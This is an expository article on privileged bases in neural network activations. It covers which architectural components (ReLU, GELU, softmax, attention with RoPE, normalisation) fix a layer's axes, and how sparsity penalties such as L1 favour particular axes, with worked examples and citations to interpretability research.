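# Privileged bases in neural network activations and how sparsity penalties select one

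## What it means for a basis to be privileged

In interpretability research, a privileged basis is a set of axes for a layer's activity that the network's architecture or training treats differently from other sets of axes. A layer responds to each input with a list of numbers, one per unit. If the layer's own axes are privileged, each number may mean something by itself. If they aren't, the numbers together still describe the layer's activity, but the axes are as arbitrary as a map grid laid down at a random angle, and a single number need not mean anything. Sparsity penalties are terms in the training loss that are smaller when most of a layer's numbers are at or near zero. Their size depends on the choice of axes, so they can favour one choice over another.

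### Two neurons, two sets of axes

Suppose a layer that reads short texts has only two units. The first outputs 1 when the text contains a digit, the second outputs 1 when the text is in French, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The pair of outputs for one text is its activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit (here, a plane). A basis is a set of axes that gives every point in that space exactly one set of coordinates. The native basis has one axis per unit, and each of these axes is a neuron. The computer stores and runs the network in this basis.

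Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates $u = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the two neurons.

| Text | Native axes ($h_1$, $h_2$) | Turned axes ($u$, $v$) |
|---|---|---|
| English, with a digit | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| French, no digit | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| French, with a digit | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The points have not moved. In either description, the first two are 1.41 apart and at a right angle as seen from the origin. A rotation is a change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles, represented by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. The rotation does change what we can learn from a single coordinate. We can tell from $h_1$ alone whether a text contains a digit, but we cannot distinguish a French text with a digit from an English text without one using only $v$, because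 $v$ is 0 for both.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. In the example, "contains a digit" has the direction (1, 0) in the native basis. A feature is basis-aligned when its direction lies along a single axis, so both features in the example are basis-aligned in the native axes, but neither is in the rotated axes. The example was built to make this easy to see, but the units in a real network have no labels, and there are infinitely many rotations to choose from.

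### The two places to look in a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector through a weight matrix, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector through another matrix.

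A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer expands the residual vector into a list of hidden values, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each value separately, and projects the result back down. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The MLP activations are the hidden values after this nonlinearity and before the projection. In a transformer, "neuron" by itself means one of these hidden units.

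### Where the term comes from, and the four claims it covers

The term goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which defines a basis as privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as ReLU, encourages features to align with its dimensions. According to the paper, only the tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations in a transformer have a privileged basis. The residual stream does not, because rotating it, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The paper concludes that looking at single coordinates of the residual stream doesn't really make sense.

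A year later Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, added that the privilege is only an incentive. Features may align with the axes or may not, but without a privileged basis there is no reason to ask. They also named a second way to create one, besides an activation function: an L1 penalty on the hidden layer. This adds to the training loss

$$\lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 = \lambda \sum_i |h_i|,$$

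where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The table above shows why the axes matter to it. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the three points cost 1, 1 and 2 in the native axes, 4 in total, and 1.41 each in the turned axes, 4.24 in total. Ordinary length is blind to the rotation and the L1 penalty is not.

Since then the word has come to cover at least four different claims.

A basis is privileged in the architectural sense if some operation in the network acts on its axes one by one, so that rotating the activations would change what the network computes. We can determine this from the architecture alone, without looking at any activations. This is still the standard sense of the term. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the residual stream as non-privileged because no operation there singles out the neuron axes.

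*Statistics.* Activations look unusual along the native axes compared with rotated ones. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed to measure this with kurtosis, which gauges how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For an activation vector with $d$ entries and mean $\bar h$,

$$\text{kurtosis}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2\right)^2}.$$

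The kurtosis of an activation vector's entries can help test whether the basis is privileged. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and about 98 for a vector of 100 entries with a single 1 and 99 zeros. If the basis is arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent draws from a Gaussian. An activation vector is a sum of such directions, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so the average kurtosis over many tokens should be 3. A value well above 3 is therefore evidence against an arbitrary basis. A value of 3 is weaker evidence for one, because features whose strengths follow a Gaussian would produce it even in a privileged basis.

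Convergence means that networks trained separately, from different random starting weights or even with different architectures, arrive at the same axes, except possibly for the order of the units. Researchers can check this without knowing what any axis means.

A basis is privileged in content when single axes carry features that a person can name, such as grammatical number or sentiment. Testing for this requires an outside list of features to compare the axes against.

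The last two come from *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), which points out that older work on single neurons had conflated them. They are logically independent, because two networks could share axes that match nothing a human would recognise, or could each have readable axes for different sets of features.

One claim can also hold without the other in practice, and the residual stream is the standard example. Its axes are arbitrary by the architectural test, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured a kurtosis far above 3 in its activations, with a few coordinates taking extreme values. After a random rotation, the kurtosis of the same activations was almost exactly 3. So an author who writes that the residual stream has no privileged basis and another who writes that it has one can both be right if they are making different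 claims.

### Privileged, basis-aligned, monosemantic

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. It is tempting to treat "privileged" and "monosemantic" as two words for the same discovery. The main reason they differ is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the activation vector is

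$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n, \qquad n > m,$$

with $m$ the number of dimensions. At most $m$ directions can stand at right angles to one another, so some of these must overlap, and one active feature then looks like a faint trace of others. The overlap does little harm if features are seldom active together. Hence the importance of sparsity, which in the toy models is simply the probability $S$ that a feature is absent:

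$$P(x_i = 0) = S.$$

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in a network small enough to inspect completely. It had ten input features of decreasing importance and five hidden neurons with a ReLU, and it was trained to reproduce its input. When features were present at least about half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were present between roughly 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. When they were present 4 percent of the time or less, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. (Five neurons make exactly ten pairs, so each neuron helped represent four features.) All of these networks had a ReLU, so their bases were privileged in the architectural sense, and only the sparsity of the data determined whether the neurons were monosemantic.

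This pattern may look cleaner than it typically is, because the experimenters trained a thousand networks at each sparsity level and displayed the one with the lowest loss. The task also doesn't require the ReLU, and the network works around it whenever it can. But they found the same shift in a second network that needed the ReLU to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Its neurons each represented a single feature when features were common and a thorough mix of features when they were rare.

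The code made of pairs also shows that a basis can be privileged even when every neuron is polysemantic. Each feature in this code uses two of the five neurons, whereas after a random rotation it would generally involve all five. Elhage and colleagues call this intermediate case partially basis-aligned, meaning that each feature's direction has few non-zero entries. De Varda and colleagues make the general point for language models that a unit may respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all units would. The right comparison for a polysemantic neuron is a random direction, so counting polysemantic neurons is not enough to show that the axes are arbitrary.

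Polysemanticity doesn't establish superposition either. In the first table, both of the turned axes respond to both features, even though there are two dimensions for the two features and nothing overlaps. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list this case among the rival explanations for polysemanticity and note that it can also arise in a privileged basis. They also list redundancy, since noise during training, such as randomly switching units off, can push a network to spread one feature over several neurons.

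The observer may also have the wrong list of features. For example, a layer can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ with neurons that respond to their sum and difference, using the identity $xy = \frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$. Anyone testing for $x$ and $y$ separately would report that these neurons are polysemantic, though the layer arguably represents the sum and difference.

### What hangs on the answer

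If the axes are arbitrary, studying single neurons reveals no more than studying random directions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) raises this concern about information in subspaces not aligned with the basis, where examining neurons will not be illuminating. The usual remedy is to learn a new set of directions, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. This requires extra training and reproduces the original activations only approximately, so it would be useful to know when it is unnecessary.

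Testing the wrong vector can make single neurons seem less useful for explaining a model than they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that suffice for a given behaviour, in this case making a verb agree with its subject. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP output, after the projection back to the residual stream, as neurons. Using the MLP activations instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and with a better method for scoring units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues suspect the reason is that the nonlinearity privileges the axes of the activations but not those of the output. That is plausible but remains a hypothesis, since the two vectors also have different numbers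 of coordinates.

The other practical question is how to compare two networks, or a network and a brain. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, observe that the popular measures all ignore rotation. One of them, the Procrustes distance, takes the responses of two equally large networks to the same inputs, as matrices $X$ and $Y$, and finds the best fit over all orthogonal matrices:

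$$\min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F.$$

Two networks whose neurons respond quite differently can score as identical. Restricting $Q$ to permutations, which only reorder the neurons, makes the measure sensitive to this difference. Using a version of the restricted measure for networks of unequal size, Khosla and Williams found that the responses of single units match across networks above chance, even in deep layers. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes across individual brains, across artificial networks, and between the two.

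There is a serious argument that ignoring rotation when comparing networks loses little information. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant shift carries one network's activations onto the other's, from strong alignment, where the individual axes match up to reordering and rescaling. It proves that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for every axis whose nonlinearity the task uses. A ReLU leaves a kink where its input crosses zero, and no linear map can remove it, so the two networks must have their kinks in the same places. Harder tasks use more axes, so more axes must match.

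The theorem requires a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, and the residual stream has none. De Varda and colleagues studied the residual streams of 12 language models. The native axes matched other models, recordings of human brain activity and a set of linguistic features slightly but consistently better than randomly rotated axes did. For the other models and the linguistic features, the native axes matched much less well than the best rotation. The theorem does not predict this small agreement between axes, and measures that ignore rotation cannot detect it.

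## Which rotations each part of a network allows

The architectural test for a layer is whether adjusting the neighbouring weights can cancel a rotation of the layer's activations. If the weights can cancel every rotation, the stored axes are arbitrary. If they can cancel only a few, those rotations show which axes the architecture treats differently.

### Linear layers and ReLU layers

Start with two layers that have no nonlinearity between them, so that the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. Multiply the hidden vector by any invertible matrix $M$, and the second layer's weights by its inverse:

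$$(W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1 x) = W_2 W_1 x.$$

If a hidden vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, and the next weight matrix is multiplied by $M^{-1}$ to undo the change, the output is the same for every input. Since $M$ may stretch and skew as well as rotate, the lengths of the hidden vectors and the angles between them are also arbitrary. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that this applies to word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, because only matrix multiplications and additions surround them. No single coordinate is a better candidate for a gender direction than any other direction, so a researcher who wants one has to construct it, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

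Now put a ReLU between the two layers, and write $z = W_1 x$ for the values that enter it. Suppose we rotate $z$ by $Q$. The next layer can undo this only if some fixed matrix $B$ relates the new outputs of the ReLU to the old ones:

$$\text{ReLU}(Qz) = B\,\text{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Let $Q$ turn each point of the plane counterclockwise by 45 degrees, so that $Qz = (z_1 - z_2,\; z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. ReLU sends every point with two negative coordinates, such as $(-1, -2)$, to zero. But the rotation moves $(-1, -2)$ to about $(0.71, -2.12)$, which ReLU turns into $(0.71, 0)$. No matrix $B$ can map the zero vector to $(0.71, 0)$, so the next layer cannot undo the rotation.

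The same idea rules out every rotation in any number of dimensions, except those that merely reorder the coordinates. Let $e_j$ be the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. ReLU sends $-e_j$ to zero, so it must also send $-Qe_j$ to zero, which means that column $j$ of $Q$ has no negative entries. This holds for every column. The rows of $Q$ are also at right angles, so for any two rows $i$ and $l$

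$$\sum_k Q_{ik} Q_{lk} = 0,$$

and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. Two rows can therefore never have non-zero entries in the same column. With as many rows as columns, that leaves exactly one non-zero entry per row, and it equals 1 because each row has length 1. So $Q$ is a permutation matrix.

The proof relies on inputs for which some units are off. If a large bias keeps every value positive, both before and after the rotation, ReLU changes nothing and the layer acts as a linear layer.

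### The intertwiner group

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, turned this test into a definition that works for any activation function $\sigma$ acting on each of $n$ coordinates separately. The intertwiner group of $\sigma$ is

$$G_\sigma = \{A \in GL_n : \text{there is a } B \in GL_n \text{ with } \sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z) \text{ for all } z\},$$

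where $GL_n$ is the set of invertible $n \times n$ matrices. It contains every change before the nonlinearity that has an equivalent linear change after it. Most of the following table comes from the paper's own, and the row for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, comes from a separate calculation in its appendix. $P$ stands for a permutation matrix and $D$ for a diagonal one.

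| Activation function | Allowed changes $A$ | Matching change $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, $\sigma(x) = x$ | Any invertible matrix | $A$ |
| Sigmoid | $P$ | $A$ |
| GELU | $P$ | $A$ |
| ReLU | $PD$, with positive entries in $D$ | $A$ |
| Leaky ReLU (slope below zero not equal to 1) | $PD$, with positive entries in $D$ | $A$ |
| Polynomial, $\sigma(x) = x^d$ with $d \geq 2$ | $PD$, with non-zero entries in $D$ | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $d$ |

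Every row but the first consists of reorderings combined with, at most, a separate rescaling or sign change for each unit. This isn't a coincidence of the examples. Differentiating the $i$-th coordinate of $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z_j$ gives

$$\sigma'\Big(\sum_k A_{ik} z_k\Big) A_{ij} = B_{ij}\, \sigma'(z_j).$$

The right-hand side depends only on $z_j$. Suppose row $i$ of $A$ had non-zero entries in columns $j$ and $k$. Changing $z_k$ would then change the left-hand side, because the slope $\sigma'$ isn't constant, but not the right-hand side. So each row of $A$ has only one non-zero entry. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for any non-linear function that is differentiable except at finitely many points. ReLU allows each coordinate to be rescaled by a positive number, since $\text{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for $a > 0$, while GELU allows no rescaling.

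Nonlinearity alone does not make a basis privileged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) includes the radial activation $\sigma(z) = f(\lVert z \rVert)\, z$, a nonlinear function that rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on its length. Rotations preserve length, so the next layer can undo any rotation. ReLU and its relatives break this symmetry by acting on each coordinate separately.

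Theorem 3.3 in Godfrey and colleagues' paper relates the group for ReLU, $G_{\text{ReLU}}$, to the coordinate axes. A ray is a half-line from the origin, and each axis $i$ has a ray made up of the non-negative multiples of $e_i$. The first half of the theorem is that $G_{\text{ReLU}}$ consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map this set of $n$ rays onto itself. The second half is that if every matrix in $G_{\text{ReLU}}$ maps the same finite set of rays onto itself, all of those rays lie along axes, in the positive or negative direction. To see why, take a ray through a vector $v$ with at least two non-zero entries, $v_i$ and $v_j$. The group contains matrices that multiply coordinate $i$ alone by any positive number $t$. Each $t$ gives a different ratio of the two entries and hence a different ray, so no finite set can contain them all.

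One could therefore recover the axes from the symmetries alone, without knowing where the ReLU was applied. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this might justify studying single neurons, and they tested the idea by rotating layers of real networks. The second half of the theorem depends on ReLU's rescalings, though. GELU's group contains only the finitely many permutations, so every ray has finitely many images, and this property doesn't distinguish the axes. (The ray through $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ has just one image, itself.) The axes of a GELU layer are still special because of the derivative argument, not this theorem.

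A particular network can allow more rotations than its activation function does, because the definition requires a $B$ that works for all $z$, whatever the surrounding weights. For example, if two hidden units square their inputs and an output adds the results, the output $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ is the same after any rotation of $z$, even though squaring allows no rotations beyond reorderings and sign changes according to the table. Zhao and colleagues describe similar hidden symmetries in ReLU networks. In the simplest case, a unit never switches on, so its bias can take many values without any effect.

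How common these exceptions are depends on the architecture. For tanh networks, the survey reports proofs that, under known conditions, two networks computing the same function must have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. Two-layer ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond reordering and positive rescaling, unless two of their neurons switch on at the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have other, hidden symmetries, and in experiments the chance of having none rose with width and fell with depth. Where the proofs apply, they rule out much more than rotations, because the function a network computes then determines its neurons up to reordering and sign flips or rescaling.

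### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Each softmax output depends on all the scores, so the argument for coordinate-by-coordinate functions doesn't apply to softmax. Reordering the scores reorders the outputs in the same way. Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves the outputs unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels.

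Softmax is not compatible with arbitrary rotations of its input. It gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, because adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change its output. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees leaves $(0, 0)$ in place and moves $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1.41)$, for which softmax gives $(0.20, 0.80)$. No matrix applied to the original outputs can reproduce the effect of this rotation, because it would have to map $(0.5, 0.5)$ both to itself and to $(0.20, 0.80)$.

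If a rotation $Q$ satisfies $\text{softmax}(Qz) = B\,\text{softmax}(z)$ for some matrix $B$ and every list of scores $z$, a geometric argument shows that $B$ is a permutation. As $z$ ranges over every possible list, the outputs of softmax fill the set of positive lists that sum to 1. With three scores, this set is the inside of a triangle with corners $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The rotated scores also range over every possible list, so $B$ maps the set onto itself. A linear map can only do this by sending corners to corners, so $B$ is a permutation. Therefore $\text{softmax}(Qz) = \text{softmax}(Bz)$, which means that $Qz$ and $Bz$ differ only by a constant added to every score. The only orthogonal matrices $Q$ that satisfy this are the permutation itself and the permutation with the sign of the scores' mean flipped, and the mean has no effect on softmax.

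Softmax privileges different axes depending on what is being scored. A transformer uses it in two places, and some experimental models use it in a third.

For each token, attention computes one score for every token it can draw information from, and softmax turns these scores into weights. The privileged axes are token positions, which does not imply that the coordinates of the vectors that produced the scores are privileged. At the output, the model computes one score for each entry in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The privileged axes here are vocabulary entries, so they are already labeled and don't need to be interpreted.

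The third place is inside the MLP. Elhage and colleagues proposed the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which replaces the usual activation function with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \ast \text{softmax}(x),$$

where $\ast$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Now the privileged axes are hidden units, and the function has a strong preference about how activity is spread over them. Take $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, with all its activity in one unit. The softmax of the first coordinate is $e^4/(e^4 + 3) \approx 0.95$, so the result is about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$, with a length of 3.8. The vector $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ also has length 4, and a rotation can carry one onto the other. But its softmax is $\frac{1}{4}$ everywhere, the result is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and the length falls to 1. Large values also suppress small ones: $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ becomes roughly $(1.9, 0, 1.9, 0)$.

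A wide layer would preserve large values less completely than these four-unit examples suggest. Among 4,096 units, a lone value of 4 would keep only 1.3 percent of its size, because each of the 4,095 zeros adds 1 to the denominator. A lone value of 12 would keep about 98 percent. Even at 4, concentrated activity would still keep more of its size than spread-out activity. If activity of length 4 were spread evenly over all the units, its output would be about 1/54 as long as the lone value's.

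SoLU alone made models perform worse, and Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it cancels any factor common to the whole vector, including the softmax denominator:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\big(x \ast e^{x}\big).$$

The LayerNorm after SoLU can restore the size of a vector that SoLU shrank for being spread across many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this lets some superposition back in, even though training with SoLU made more neurons interpretable. The axes remain privileged in the combined function because the LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator, and the remaining $x e^x$ acts on each coordinate separately.

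### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's residual vector by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. The score that one token with residual vector $x$ gives another with residual vector $y$ is the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key:

$$(W_Q x)^\top (W_K y) = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y.$$

Attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. For any invertible $\Lambda$, replacing $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$ leaves this product unchanged. Queries and keys therefore have no privileged axes, lengths or angles.

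KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in long conversations, discards stored keys according to the angles between them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that two sets of weights with identical outputs could make KeyDiff discard different tokens. They object to the explanation of why the method works, though not to the claim that it works, because angles between keys aren't a property of the function the model computes. As an alternative, they derive a distance between keys that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. It is the mean squared change in attention scores when one key is substituted for the other.

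Values behave the same way. The head takes a weighted average of the value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$. Averaging is linear, so applying an invertible matrix to every value vector applies it to the average too, and $W_O$ can absorb the inverse. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) recounts a proof that, leaving aside exceptional weights, two attention layers compute the same function only if they differ by these invertible matrices and the order of their heads.

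Most recent language models complicate the picture for queries and keys by using rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair turns by one radian per token and later pairs turn more slowly. The score now depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens, through a rotation matrix $R(\tau)$ that sits between the weights:

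$$x^\top W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K\, y.$$

The change of axes cancels at every distance only if it commutes with $R(\tau)$ for all $\tau$. A matrix that commutes with rotations at different speeds cannot mix their planes, so it acts on each pair of coordinates independently. Within a pair, it can only rotate and rescale uniformly. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. Tran and colleagues prove that the reduced group is again complete.

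RoPE falls between the two previous cases because it privileges a set of planes but not the axes within each plane. Angles between keys also remain arbitrary, as Yao and colleagues note, because enlarging one plane but not another changes them. RoPE isn't applied to value vectors, so it doesn't restrict their basis.

### MLP layers with and without gates

A standard MLP layer applies ReLU or GELU to its hidden units, so the weights on either side can again compensate for reordering the units and, with ReLU, for rescaling each by a positive factor. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) builds a transformer equivalent to a given one by rotating the residual stream and the attention vectors, but it only reorders the MLP's hidden units.

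One can rotate the MLP activations after the nonlinearity and put the reverse rotation into the projection that follows without changing the network's output. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this to store activations with fewer bits. But the nonlinearity prevents the preceding weights from producing the rotated activations, so the model must perform at least part of the rotation as an extra step each time it runs. Rotating attention values needs no extra step, because the rotation can be merged into the weights on both sides.

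Many newer models use gated MLPs, which compute two lists of hidden values and multiply them together:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x) \ast (W_2 x).$$

The multiplication would privilege the hidden units even if $\sigma$ did nothing. Suppose we apply matrices $A$ and $C$ to the two lists $a$ and $b$, and want a matrix $B$ with $(Aa) \ast (Cb) = B(a \ast b)$ for all $a$ and $b$. The right-hand side contains only products of matching coordinates, $a_j b_j$. Coordinate $i$ of the left-hand side contains the terms $A_{ij} C_{ik}\, a_j b_k$, and those with $j \neq k$ vanish only if row $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $C$ each have a single non-zero entry, in the same column. So $A$ and $C$ must reorder the two lists in the same way, and can otherwise only rescale individual units or change their signs. When $\sigma$ is GELU, we can rescale only the ungated list.

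### Normalisation and the residual stream

The residual stream passes through additions and matrix multiplications, so without normalisation it could be rotated as freely as a word embedding. The transformer normalises the stream before each layer, and whether the axes matter depends on the type of normalisation.

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This is the radial case from above. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so $\text{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$. RMSNorm usually then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, which generally does not commute with a rotation. But those scales form a diagonal matrix in front of the next layer's weights, and *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies them into the weights before rotating anything.

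LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the reason LayerNorm doesn't commute with arbitrary rotations. *KroQuant* (2026) checked the difference numerically with a random rotation of 64 coordinates. Normalising before or after the rotation gave the same result to within 0.000002 for RMSNorm, but for LayerNorm entries differed by up to 0.92.

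The direction that LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes makes the same angle with every neuron axis, so it doesn't privilege any of them. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) moves the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the residual stream and the learned scales into the weights that read from it. This leaves an equivalent network whose only normalization is RMSNorm.

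In such a network, any rotation $Q$ of the residual stream leaves the output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. Rotating the embeddings makes the stream start as $Qx$ instead of $x$, and RMSNorm preserves the rotation. Each layer reads the stream through $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top$ instead of $W_{\text{in}}$, which removes the rotation, so the computation inside the layer is unchanged. The layer writes back through $Q W_{\text{out}}$, and the sum $Qx + Qz = Q(x + z)$ is the original stream, rotated. The final matrix, which turns the stream into vocabulary scores, also removes $Q$. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same rotation has to apply to the embeddings, all layers and the output, because each layer's output is added to the stream. Each attention head, by contrast, can have its own change of axes.

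Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the stream onto its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and deleted those with the least variation. They removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while preserving 99 percent of its performance on tasks it had received no examples of. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) instead embeds the stream in a larger space without changing the function, so even the number of residual coordinates is partly a matter of convention.

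The table gathers the results for a transformer whose normalisation has the rotation-friendly form.

| Vector | Changes of axes the weights can absorb | Privileged axes by construction |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, residual stream, MLP output after projection | Any rotation, the same throughout the model | None |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix, separately for each head | None |
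| Queries and keys with RoPE | Rotation and rescaling within each pair of coordinates | None, but the pairs form privileged planes |
| Values | Any invertible matrix, separately for each head* | None |
| Attention scores and weights | None that mix positions | Token positions |
| MLP activations, ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | Hidden units |
| MLP activations, GELU | Reordering | Hidden units |
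| MLP activations, gated | Reordering, and rescaling through the ungated list | Hidden units |
| Vocabulary scores | None that mix entries | Vocabulary entries |

*In models where several heads share one set of values, those heads also share the matrix.

### What the symmetry argument leaves open

A layer can have privileged axes and still represent every feature along some other direction. Suppose two features have non-negative strengths $a$ and $b$, and a layer's two ReLU units output $a + b$ and $a + 2b$. Both values are non-negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. The next layer can recover $a$ as twice the first output minus the second, and $b$ as the second minus the first. Both units respond to both features, yet the network performs exactly as well as one with a separate neuron for each. The proof that a ReLU layer doesn't tolerate rotation still applies here, but it doesn't determine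 which directions represent the features. They line up with the axes only if something else favors that alignment, such as a task that needs the units to switch off or a penalty on spreading activity over several units.

The argument also doesn't cover what training does to axes that are arbitrary by construction. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports a dispute over this point. One group of researchers held that comparisons between networks should disregard any invertible linear map, since the next layer could reverse it. Another group objected that such maps affect training even when they don't change the function the finished network computes. The extreme coordinates of the residual stream give this objection some support, since Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute them to the Adam optimizer.

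Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact about that model, even if equivalent weights have a different geometry. But a property that changes between equivalent sets of weights belongs to the weights and the procedure that produced them, not to the function they compute. Anyone who wants to generalise from such a property therefore has to show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs. They add that researchers rarely do this.

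## Which axes a sparsity penalty selects

The squared, or L2, penalty depends only on an activation vector's length, so unlike the L1 penalty it cannot favour one set of axes over a rotated one. Weight decay, the squared penalty on weights that most training runs include, is unchanged by rotation for the same reason. Whittington and Dorrell note in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) that every such penalty except L2 breaks the rotational symmetry. A penalty that breaks the symmetry selects the axes that carry separate variables only if it is lowest on those axes, which depends on how the variables behave.

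### Four distributions and one rotation

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose a layer has two units that can output any number, positive or negative. The layer could give each variable its own unit, or it could output the same pair turned by 45 degrees. The average L1 costs of the two options are

$$E|s_1| + E|s_2| \qquad \text{and} \qquad E\left|\frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right| + E\left|\frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{2}}\right|.$$

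If the variables are symmetric around zero, the second expression equals $\sqrt{2}\,E|s_1 + s_2|$. The total variance is 2 in both cases, so neither has a lower penalty merely because its activations are scaled down.

In this example, two independent variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are each zero 90 percent of the time and otherwise equal $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ or $-3.16$ with equal probability, so each has variance 1. On the true axes, the average L1 penalty is $0.1 \times 3.16 = 0.316$ per unit, or 0.632 for the two. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the units are $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These have the same average size, so their total penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,E|s_1 + s_2|$. Exactly one variable is active 18 percent of the time, and the sum then has size 3.16. Both are active 1 percent of the time, and the sum is then equally likely to have size 0 or 6.32, which again averages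 3.16. This gives $E|s_1 + s_2| = 0.19 \times 3.16 = 0.601$ and a total penalty of 0.850, compared with 0.632 on the true axes.

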